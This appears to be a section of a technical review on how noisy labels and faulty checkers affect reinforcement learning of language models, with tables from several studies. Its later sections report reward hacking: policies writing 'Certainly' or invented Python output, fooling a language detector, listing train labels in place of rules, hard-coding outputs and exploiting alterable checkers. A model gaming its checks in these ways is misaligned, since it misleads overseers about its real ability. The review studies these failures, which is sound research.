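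J is 0.8 whether 10% of whole groups or 10% of individual rollouts have the wrong reward, but the outcomes can still differ, and Plesner and colleagues' algebra explains why. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so at a 10% rate, nine groups in ten give the same update as a perfect check and the tenth pushes the policy in the opposite direction. When rollouts are flipped independently, 57% of groups of 8 contain at least one flip, which distorts the ranking within the group.

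Groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong probably add to the difference, and they become common as the policy approaches a score of 90. If all 8 rollouts are correct and every reward flips, all 8 get a 0 and the group still gives no signal. If only one reward flips, that correct rollout gets an advantage of −2.65.

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the rewards of individual rollouts and found much larger losses for some models. Most of their runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. On GSM8K, with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell 30.7 points, from 65.69% with clean rewards to 34.98%. On MATH, with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points, while Qwen3-4B lost 27.4.

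The table compares runs with low J, plus one run with high J from Plesner and colleagues.

| Experiment | Flips | J | Clean score | Score with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 75.85 | 72.02 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 30% of wrong and 40% of correct rollouts | 0.3 | 52.76 | 52.56 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 30% of wrong and 40% of correct rollouts | 0.3 | 52.24 | 24.87 |
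| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 70% of correct rollouts | 0.3 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 30% of groups | 0.4 | 89.0 | about 87 |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 10% of rollouts | 0.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 |

### Why the losses differ so much

Part of the variation comes from the training budget. If J = 0.3 makes learning about three times slower, a run that stops after a fixed number of steps ends with a lower score, even if it would have caught up later. Gupta and Joshi note that El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty and without clipping. Clipping is a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change a rollout's probability. In a short test, restoring it raised the score with noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the training setup accounts for part of the drop in score.

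The effect of the KL penalty depends on its weight, β. For Dr. GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues' objective implies that the policy's odds of success at the endpoint are its starting odds multiplied by e^(J/β). If β is 0.25, a policy that starts at 20% success (odds of 1 to 4) ends at about 93% with a perfect check (J = 1) and about 45% with J = 0.3. If β is 0.01, it ends at practically 100% in both cases. A weak penalty therefore can't explain a large loss by itself.

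The effect of reward errors also depends on the model being trained. In El Mansouri and colleagues' noisy MATH runs, Qwen3-4B finished more than nine points below the smaller Qwen3-1.7B (24.87% against 34.24%), although J was the same for both. Llama-3.2-3B lost less at J = 0.3 than at J = 0.7, which must be partly chance. Some models train badly even with perfect rewards. In Plesner and colleagues' clean runs, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 65.8 and then fell to 50.5, so its collapse in Lv and colleagues' experiment may be partly due to instability that it shows without noise.

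The benchmark can also exaggerate how well a policy tolerates noise. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that even random rewards, whose J is 0, noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. Gupta and Joshi list several possible explanations, including that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a question, sharply lowers the scores of untrained Qwen2.5 models. Some of the rise from 4.82% to 72.02% may therefore reflect ability the model already had. However, Lv and colleagues' policy didn't learn with 50% of questions flipped, so the gain in their setup did depend on the rewards carrying some information.

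These experiments suggest that the sign of J usually predicts the direction of training, but they don't establish a safe value of J. A developer who wants to know how much a noisy check will reduce accuracy would have to measure it on their own model, with their own settings.

### What an average J hides

When a model writes a separate checker for each task, J varies between tasks, and the average may describe none of them. Lv and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case. With 40% of questions flipped, J is −1 on those questions and +1 on the rest, for an average of 0.2. If the policy learned each question separately, as the analysis by Rad and colleagues assumes, it would master the sound questions and unlearn the flipped ones. The high test score suggests that what it learned from the sound questions carried over to the others. Such transfer would presumably be weaker if the faulty checkers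 were concentrated in one kind of task, because there would be few sound examples of that kind to learn from.

All-reject checkers distort the average differently. In one set of GPT-6-astra's checkers from Yin and colleagues' benchmark, they lowered the average J from about 0.89 to 0.59. With that set, about two thirds of the tasks would train almost normally and the rest not at all, whereas random errors with a J of 0.59 would slow every task to a bit more than half speed.

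A developer who sees an average of 0.59 might train longer. That would help if the errors were random, but it can't help with tasks whose checkers reject every answer.

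## What wrong answer keys do to training

A wrong answer key makes the checker repeat the same mistake every time the question returns, whereas a random flip affects only one visit. On a question with a wrong key, TPR is 0, as the first section showed, and TNR is 1 − q, where q is the share of wrong rollouts that match the key. J, which is TPR + TNR − 1, is therefore −q, so it falls further below 0 as more wrong rollouts match the key.

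### One question over many visits

Suppose 3 of 8 rollouts give the wrong answer listed in the key, 2 give the right answer, and 3 give other wrong answers. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO gives each rollout that matches the key an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five −0.77, so it penalizes the two correct rollouts as much as the three with other wrong answers.

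The next time the question comes up, more rollouts will probably match the wrong key. When 6 of the 8 do, a matching rollout gets an advantage of only +0.58, but a correct one gets −1.73. Once all 8 match, every reward is 1, the advantages are all zero, and the policy appears in the training log to have mastered the question.

Extra training averages out occasional random flips in the reward, because most visits to a problem still push the policy towards the right answer. But when the answer key is wrong, every visit that produces a signal pushes the policy away from the right answer, so extra training reinforces the mistake.

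A key whose answer none of the 8 rollouts gives produces no signal, so it wastes computation without misleading the policy.

### Keys the policy can and cannot reach

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label inactive if the policy has zero probability of producing a rollout with that answer, and active otherwise. By this definition nearly every wrong label is active, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. In practice, it matters whether the answer appears in a group of rollouts. An answer that the policy gives 5% of the time appears in 34% of groups of 8 and 56% of groups of 16, so the same key can be active more often in one training setup than in another. A key can also become active later, as the policy's answers change.

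The source of a wrong key probably affects whether any rollouts match it. A key in which a typing error turned 12 into 21 will match few rollouts. A key written by a model that makes the same mistakes as the policy, such as the miscount of 2,200 triangles, is more likely to match some. A wrong key chosen by majority vote among the policy's own rollouts always matches some of them.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions and corrupted between 10% and 90% of the labels. Inactive labels were text that the model was unlikely to produce. Active labels replaced the right key during training with a wrong answer that the policy itself had generated. Unlike an ordinary wrong key, an active label can reward a different mistake each time training returns to the question, but it always rewards a mistake the policy makes. The table gives the average scores on six mathematics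 benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model scored 24.8 on mathematics and 27.7 on the other subjects. Training with 90% inactive labels still raised its mathematics score by more than 11 points, from only 80 sound questions, while training with 90% active labels lowered both scores. Between 30% and 70%, scores with the two kinds of label differ by less than 2 points on mathematics, though the gap is clearer in the other subjects. Differences of a point or two on mathematics mean little because the scores are uneven. With inactive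 labels, they fell 5.8 points between 10% and 30% and barely changed after that.

The collapse at 90% is consistent with how J averages across questions. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that 30% of wrong rollouts match an active label, so that J is −0.3 on those questions and +1 on questions with correct labels. With 70% wrong labels, the average J is 0.30 − 0.21 = +0.09, and with 90% it is 0.10 − 0.27 = −0.17. Wrong keys can do less harm than the flipped questions of Lv and colleagues, where J is −1, because most wrong rollouts still get 0 under a wrong key.

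### Early learning on mislabelled questions

Lv and colleagues' results suggested that what a policy learns from sound questions carries over to the others, and Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence of this. In a run with half the labels wrong, they tracked whether the policy's most common answer to each question was truly correct. Early in training, this accuracy rose at a similar rate on the sound and mislabelled questions. Later it kept rising on the sound questions and lagged on the others. In the run with active labels, accuracy in both groups rose above 60% and then levelled off.

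Yang and colleagues attribute the early gains to shared weights. An update that improves reasoning on a sound question can also make the right answer more likely on a mislabelled one. Their theorem puts the share of wrong labels that the policy can tolerate in this early phase at

ρ = γG₁ / (γG₁ + G₂)

γ measures how much updates on sound questions help with mislabelled ones, and G₁ and G₂ are the average sizes of the advantages on sound and mislabelled questions. If γ is 0.5 and G₁ equals G₂, the policy can tolerate wrong labels on a third of the questions. With the same γ, if G₂ is a third of G₁, it can tolerate 60%.

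The theorem also assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. This is reasonable for a typing error on an easy question, but it fails when the key repeats the mistake that the policy makes most often. Even where the assumption holds, a short run can make wrong keys look harmless, because the damage appears only after the early gains. (Yang and colleagues also use the early phase to replace suspect labels, a method that belongs to a later section.)

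### Gains from labels that were supposed to be wrong

R. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported results that seemed to show that label quality hardly matters. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. The researchers also trained the model on labels they believed were all wrong, and its accuracy came within 5% of what it reached with correct labels.

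Zhu and Kang argue that the second result is invalid, because at least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right. They removed those and trained the same model on the remaining questions with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question and three passes through the data. They compared four kinds of reward:

- a reward for matching the correct key;
- a reward for matching the wrong label, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had originally produced;
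- a reward for matching a random whole number between 1 and 1,000;
- a reward for putting any answer in the required box, whatever the answer was.

Training with the wrong labels instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another American competition. The figures in an appendix are 8.6, 11.4 and 8.9. The policy trained on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded for format alone, and did up to 5.6 points worse on some benchmarks. This suggests that any gain over the untrained model came from learning where to put the answer, since a rollout must present its answer correctly to match any key, right or wrong.

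Random numbers as answer keys did much more damage. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, and Zhu and Kang stopped these runs after two passes because pilot runs had collapsed. Some of the numbers must have matched rollouts, because otherwise all the rewards would have been 0 and the policy would not have changed. A single match among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87, the square root of 15, so occasional matches could produce large updates unrelated to the question.

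The removed labels may not explain the whole disagreement with Shao and colleagues. When Zhu and Kang mixed correct and wrong labels, the average loss rose from 1.5 points at 10% wrong to 9.8 points at 100%. If the loss grows evenly between those points, making 16.4% of the labels correct would recover only about 1.5 points, but the two studies' results on MATH-500 differ by about 4 points. Differences in training software or evaluation may explain the rest. The first few correct labels may also help much more than later ones. The original set contained about 2,500 correct labels, and Yang and colleagues' policy improved a great deal with only 80.

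The average training reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because the wrong labels were the base model's own answers, which it could easily produce again. A developer who watched only the reward would have preferred the dataset with wrong labels. The policy's outputs also became less varied, and its average response on AIME shrank from 1,343 tokens (word fragments) to 932.

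Zhu and Kang also counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The policy trained on wrong labels beat the untrained model when each had one attempt but fell up to 6.1 points behind when they had more. Average accuracy can therefore rise even as the model stops solving some problems it used to solve occasionally. The run with wrong labels peaked at around step 200 of 600 and then declined, so stopping early would have made the labels look better.

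### Why random rewards appeared to work

Random rewards don't depend on labels, so mislabelled data can't explain the gains from them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes that these gains come from benchmark contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before reinforcement learning began. To check this, the researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

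One problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B was given only the opening words, which mention neither 2²⁴ nor powers, yet it completed the question word for word and correctly answered 7. The tested version of LiveMathBench appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. When given the first 60% of each of its problems, neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama reproduced the rest of any problem, and they answered 2.0% and 1.0% of the incomplete problems correctly, respectively.

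The researchers link this memory to clipping, which switches off an update once it has moved a token's probability more than 20% above or below its previous value. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, and the pushes normally cancel. But a token with a probability of 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would make 102%, so clipping can block only the downward pushes. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely. If the model has memorised an answer, random rewards can make it more likely to write that answer.

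Part of the gain from random rewards may only undo damage done by the chat template. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* replicated the experiment, random rewards mostly returned the model to the score it had without the template. The gains were marginal for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version its developers had already trained with a template.

To test the idea on problems no model had seen, the researchers generated random arithmetic expressions, 1,000 with 5 steps and 1,000 with 10, and kept 300 of each for testing. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards, and rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer, gave at best small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems. Rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

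This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it doesn't show that memory is why they helped on MATH-500. The new problems have long decimal answers, and the researchers gave partial credit for close answers instead of the usual pass-or-fail reward, so the two experiments differ in more than contamination. Gupta and Joshi describe two rival explanations. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens the model's existing habit of reasoning in a style like computer code. Another study argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and credits the strength of the starting model, since it also found gains on models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

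Contamination is a weaker objection to Zhu and Kang's results. Two of their five benchmarks, AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, appeared after the last update to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the losses on the AIME and AMC benchmarks were about as large as on MATH-500. They also compared two policies that started from the same model, so both began with any answers that model had memorized.

### Algorithms that were meant to tolerate noise

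Several methods for noisy rewards assume that the errors are random. Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO with half the labels wrong:

- Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation;
- PGFC, the correction by Cai and colleagues, which adjusts rewards for the error rate;
- TIS, which corrects for differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the policy;
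- DAPO, which combines the selective sampling mentioned in the first section with different clipping limits;
- SAPO, which adapts the strength of clipping to the advantages.

None of the methods beat ordinary GRPO on the same noisy data by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct labels. PGFC failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate.

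This is roughly what we would expect from how a wrong key works. In the earlier example, 3 rollouts match the key and 2 are correct. If a correction changes the reward for passing from 1 to 2, the matching rollouts still get more reward than the correct ones. Clipping can make each update smaller, but it doesn't reverse the direction. DAPO's sampling discards groups whose rewards are all equal, which removes the inactive keys and keeps the active ones. All these methods work within a single group, and a group doesn't contain the information that its key is wrong.

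### Errors that people made

The labels in these experiments came from models or random number generators. To study naturally occurring errors, Zhu and Kang used the 600 database questions from BIRD, of which they had corrected 62%. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original questions and on the corrected ones. They evaluated the models on the separate set of questions with Arcwise's corrections.

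All five models were less accurate when trained on the original items than on the corrected ones, by 5.7% to 12.1%, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. (Zhu and Kang round this range to 5–12% in one place and 6–12% in another.) PGFC didn't help consistently here either. With an assumed noise rate of 62%, it left the models 5.1% to 16.3% behind, and on GPT-OSS-120B it did significantly worse than ordinary GRPO.

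Some of the loss may come from the policy learning the key writers' conventions. For example, the "best" customer could mean the one who spent the most or the one who ordered most often. If the original keys consistently use one reading, a policy learns it, and a corrected test that uses the other reading will mark it wrong. This is still harmful if users want the corrected reading, but it isn't the same as losing the ability to write SQL, and an accuracy score can't distinguish the two.

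Dataset size also matters. With only 600 questions and ten passes through them, training returns to each wrong key ten times. A larger dataset with the same error rate would give the policy fewer chances to learn each mistake, though it might also contain more keys with the same mistaken convention.

### A study that found much more tolerance

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, replacing between 0% and 90% of the answer keys with wrong ones. With up to 30% wrong keys, test performance in most settings stayed close to that of models trained on the original keys. The Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys. The Llama models lost accuracy on those subjects when 50% or more of the keys were wrong, as did the Qwen models on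 the graph puzzles.

The model was at least as likely to give the wrong answers in these keys as those in Zhu and Kang's. For each question, Rahman and colleagues sampled 96 responses from the model before training and used its most frequent wrong answer as the key. The keys then stayed fixed for 496 updates of 64 questions each, so training went through a set of 2,048 questions about 15 times. If the argument about repetition is right, this should have done more harm than Zhu and Kang's three passes.

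The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Rahman and colleagues kept only questions that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, spread as evenly as possible over those solve counts. When the model solves a question 15 times in 16, even its most common wrong answer is rare. A wrong answer that it gives 2% of the time appears in only about 15% of groups of 8, while one that it gives 30% of the time appears in 94%. Zhu and Kang used questions that the base model had answered wrongly, including any it could never solve, so on many of them the model was probably less likely to give the right answer before training.

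The training rewards are consistent with these results. Zhu and Kang's policy earned far more reward from wrong labels than from correct ones, whereas in most of Rahman and colleagues' settings, more wrong keys meant lower reward throughout training. This suggests that right answers were easier for Rahman and colleagues' policy to produce than wrong ones.

Other differences are harder to weigh. Rahman and colleagues used a learning rate one fifth as large as Zhu and Kang's and added a mild KL penalty, which Zhu and Kang did not use. Both changes would slow the learning of wrong keys. Rahman and colleagues also averaged over 16 sampled answers to each test question, while Zhu and Kang took the model's single most likely answer. A result that is "close to clean" may still include a modest loss. If the loss in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment grew evenly with the share of wrong labels,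 it would be only about 3 points at 30%, which is easy to miss on a graph of training curves.

### Why some models resist wrong keys

Rahman and colleagues' Llama model earned nearly the same training reward on mathematics at every level of corruption. It learned wrong keys about as easily as right ones, so its reward did not reveal the corruption. The researchers had a language model judge whether the reasoning in each rollout supported its final answer. On mathematics, it found that the reasoning supported Llama's correct answers much less often than Qwen's. They conclude that Llama was memorising answers, which a model can do whether the answers are right or wrong.

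In a separate experiment with only 8 training questions and correct keys, Llama-3.2-3B came within 1% of its highest average reward after 55 updates, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Models that reached this point sooner tended to tolerate wrong keys less. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model that improves slowly and steadily is learning methods it can reuse, while one that improves rapidly is fitting individual answers.

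To test whether preparation before reinforcement learning could change the effect of wrong answer keys, researchers continued pretraining the Llama-3.2-3B base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained it to imitate solutions to 43,500 problems, either with the full reasoning or with only the final solution. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning with 70% of the answer keys wrong.

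Without the extra pretraining, the base model gained little from imitating either final solutions or full reasoning. With it, imitating final solutions gave modest gains, while imitating full reasoning gave the largest gains and the highest share of responses whose reasoning supported the answer. This is better evidence than a comparison between Llama and Qwen, which were trained differently in many ways, because the starting model was the same.

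The extra pretraining data could have included benchmark problems, so memorisation could explain some of the gain on mathematics. But the same combination also scored highest on a set of hard science questions, where memorised competition problems would help little.

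## What happens when a faulty checker rewards a learnable mistake

A wrong answer key rewards one answer to one question, but an error in a checking program can affect every task, because the same code often scores them all. If a program accepts any response that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to write that word and earn reward on every question the program scores.

### Planting errors in an arithmetic check

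Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. A program generated new questions with exact answers for every step, so the researchers could track the true reward throughout training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps, using four rollouts for each of 64 questions per step. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker.

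The main runs used random errors and three kinds of systematic error. In the first kind, the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format. In the second, it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. With a tolerance of 10%, any answer between about 71.7 and 87.6 would pass in the example above. In the third, it accepted any response that contained a chosen word.

Egashira and colleagues sorted the results into four outcomes. In an ideal run, the checker makes almost no errors. A delayed run learns more slowly but ends near the ideal run's true reward. A plateaued run improves, then stalls well below that level. In a collapsed run, the true reward falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table shows the share of 500 new questions that the trained models answered correctly in a single attempt.

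| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
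| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors mostly caused delays, although OLMo3-7B finished 13.5 points behind when the check rejected half of its correct answers. The results were much worse when the check accepted a recognisable kind of wrong answer.

### False negatives that the policy can avoid

The format error did little damage because the policy could change its format. If two rollouts are correct but one uses the rejected format, that rollout gets 0 and the other gets 1, so GRPO makes the accepted format more common. Once the policy has switched, the check makes few errors and training proceeds almost normally.

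In an extreme version of the experiment, the checker rejected every response in English. Nearly all correct rollouts failed at first, so J was close to 0, and a developer who measured the checker then would have called it useless. The policies still learned, but after a longer delay. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, while OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misclassify its responses. Both policies regained their arithmetic ability, but neither wrote in a way a designer would want.

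This escape is possible only if some correct response passes, which never happens with the all-reject checkers described earlier.

### Near misses, "Certainly" and "python"

When the check accepted near misses, the policy soon produced answers close enough to pass. The false positive rate was almost 100% by about step 50. After that, nearly every rollout received a reward of 1, the advantages were zero, and learning stopped. The policy kept the skills it had already gained, because being approximately right doesn't conflict with being exactly right.

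Accuracy reached a similar plateau when the checker passed wrong answers that began with "Certainly". The policy began its responses with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. Since these responses passed even when the answer was wrong, training did little to improve it further. The policy may have improved even less than it appears from the table, because the untrained Qwen3-1.7B already scored 53.3% when the researchers sampled its answers with less randomness.

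With "python", the policy replaced its usual working with something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output. For the sum above, one response ended with −33.054 instead of 79.637. The code was never run, so these answers were nearly always wrong.

A group of four rollouts shows how the collapse begins. Suppose three use ordinary working, of which one is correct, and the fourth writes invented code with a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The correct rollout and the code rollout each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1, and the other two get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. The advantages sum to −1 for ordinary working and +1 for invented code, so the update favours the code. When all four rollouts contain code, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the group does not move the policy back towards ordinary working.

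J doesn't predict this collapse. The check accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 1 and its J equalled its TNR, which can't be negative. Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts progress whenever J is above 0, but it assumes a policy chooses only between correct and wrong answers. Here the policy also chose between two ways of answering, and the check gave the worse one more reward.

### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

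To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern t, such as a word or phrase:

C(t) = average of A* over the rollouts that contain t

A* is the advantage a rollout would get from a perfect check. In the first section's example of 8 rollouts, the 2 correct ones have an A* of +1.73 and the others have −0.58. If a phrase appears in both correct rollouts and two wrong ones, C is +0.58. If it appears only in wrong ones, C is −0.58. A positive C therefore means that the phrase tends to accompany correct work.

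The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 separate times, each time with a check that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. The table shows four of them.

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
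| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even when they were fairly rare at the start, because they spread along with the correct reasoning they accompanied. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage could be harmless or disastrous. "Let me verify" disappeared from the responses, and the policy learned almost normally. "Reason step by", which is part of the instructions, had nearly the same conditional advantage but was about twice as common at the start, and the policy trained with it ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

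A phrase with a frequency of 5.9% appears in about 22% of groups of four, compared with 42% for one at 12.8%. As with wrong answer keys, larger groups would make both more likely to appear. The experiment provides little evidence about behaviours much rarer than 5%. A developer also can't calculate conditional advantage without a trustworthy check on at least a sample of rollouts.

### Why a low starting error rate is poor reassurance

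A low error rate on the untrained policy's rollouts doesn't show that a check is safe. Egashira and colleagues took the check that accepted near misses and halved its accepted range, so that near misses passed on only one side of the right answer. This check made strictly fewer errors at the start, but the trained policies did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

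The effect of a faulty check also depends on the starting policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty check had the same effect as a perfect one. But most of the near-miss checks made this model collapse, while they only caused the base models to plateau. This is probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers, so the checks gave it no incentive to be exact.

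Some systematic errors are harder to exploit. When the checker accepted wrong responses of a certain length, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. The exception was a length of around 300 tokens, close to what the policy writes anyway.

The effect also depends on how reliably the checker makes the mistake. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, the runs no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen3-1.7B began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy did not learn to use the word. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on a perfect check and doesn't change when the faulty one rewards the word less often. A simpler explanation is that doing the arithmetic eventually earns the reward about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for using the word.

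The main outcomes were the same over three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But they come from one simple task with hand-made errors, and real checkers may have several faults at once.

### When training on leaky tests did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors that nobody had planted. The original MBPP exercises have about three tests each, and a later project, MBPP+, added about 105 per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in another five. Both sets used the same tasks, seeds and settings. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, with 1.5 points as the threshold for a harmful difference.

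Both policies then attempted 292 held-out exercises from MBPP and another benchmark, graded with the extra tests. The policy trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with an upper 95% bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The policy trained on the original tests had earned 8.37 points more reward during training, so the leaky tests inflated its reward without measurably affecting its ability.

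The leaks were concentrated in exercises that Zhang had marked before training because some of the untrained model's programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On those exercises, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. In about 12% of groups with at least one program that passed the original tests, every such program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed them.

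The policy did not drift towards these programs, though it could have. False positives made up 14.5% of rewards in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is no clear change. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found no increase in either. New 800-step runs with those two models also showed no increase, though for one of them the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

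Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made and didn't teach new ones. On 9 of 11 persistent leaks, the untrained models' false positives contained the same characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. On the largest leak, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so the policy hadn't converged on a single exploit.

Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment under written rules and confirmed 1,342 (47.57%) as real bugs. The others had various causes, including invalid inputs, time limits and extra tests that rejected correct code. The confirmed share was 68.84% under an earlier version of the rules, and 45.37% and 62.78% in the two other models. The comparison is therefore between a check that accepts some wrong programs and one that rejects some correct ones.

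The result also does not rule out harm. Training improved the policies by only about 2 to 3 points on held-out MBPP exercises and less on the other benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of a two-point gain. The reported totals also imply 16 rollouts per step, so a 400-step run visited each exercise only about three times, which gave an error that recurs on one exercise little chance to accumulate.

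### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found an error that did grow. Their tasks describe a set of trains, some of which go east and some west, and ask for a general rule that explains the difference. If the train with a red car goes east and the train with a blue car goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east. The usual checker applies the answer to the trains in the question and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. An answer that lists which trains go east also passes, although the instructions ask for a pattern and such a list gives no information about other trains.

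The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with this checker and one with a stricter version. The stricter checker renames the trains and cars before it applies the answer, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails. When the model trained with the original checker, the rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept rising while the reward from the stricter checker levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the model trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

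This is direct evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, though it rests on one run of each kind. Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 tasks. GPT-5-nano gave answers that passed only the usual checker on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-4o and other models that the researchers believe had no RLVR training gave no such answers. That comparison is weaker evidence, because OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training to confirm which models had RLVR.

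*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar split, in which the training reward from a learned judge diverged from the true reward after about 450 iterations, while the reward from a rule-based matcher stayed close to it.

### Why one error grew and the other did not

The two cases differ most in how many tasks reward the same mistake. A program that forgets an edge case in one MBPP exercise earns no reward on the next, which has different edge cases. A list of labels passes on every train task, so every question reinforces the same habit, as with "python" in the arithmetic study. This explanation is an inference, since neither experiment varied how many tasks rewarded a mistake, but *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides some support for it. The paper reports 325 training runs on programming problems whose checks had known weaknesses. In one setting, most of the incorrect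 programs that passed were at first ordinary wrong solutions. Programs that hard-coded particular outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate.

Exploits that were more common before training didn't reliably take over sooner. Deng and colleagues measured the step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited the check, and it varied even between repeated runs with the same settings. More rollouts per problem could make that step come earlier.

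Whether a policy learns to exploit a faulty checker also depends on what it learned beforehand. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study trained eight models on a task whose checker the models could alter, and only two learned to exploit it. Six models were first trained to imitate worked examples, 1.2% of which contained exploits. Two of the six, both Qwen models, then began exploiting the checker within 100 steps, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly did so at all. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that such behaviour can carry over to other problems after training. On LeetCode problems, exploits made up as much as 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

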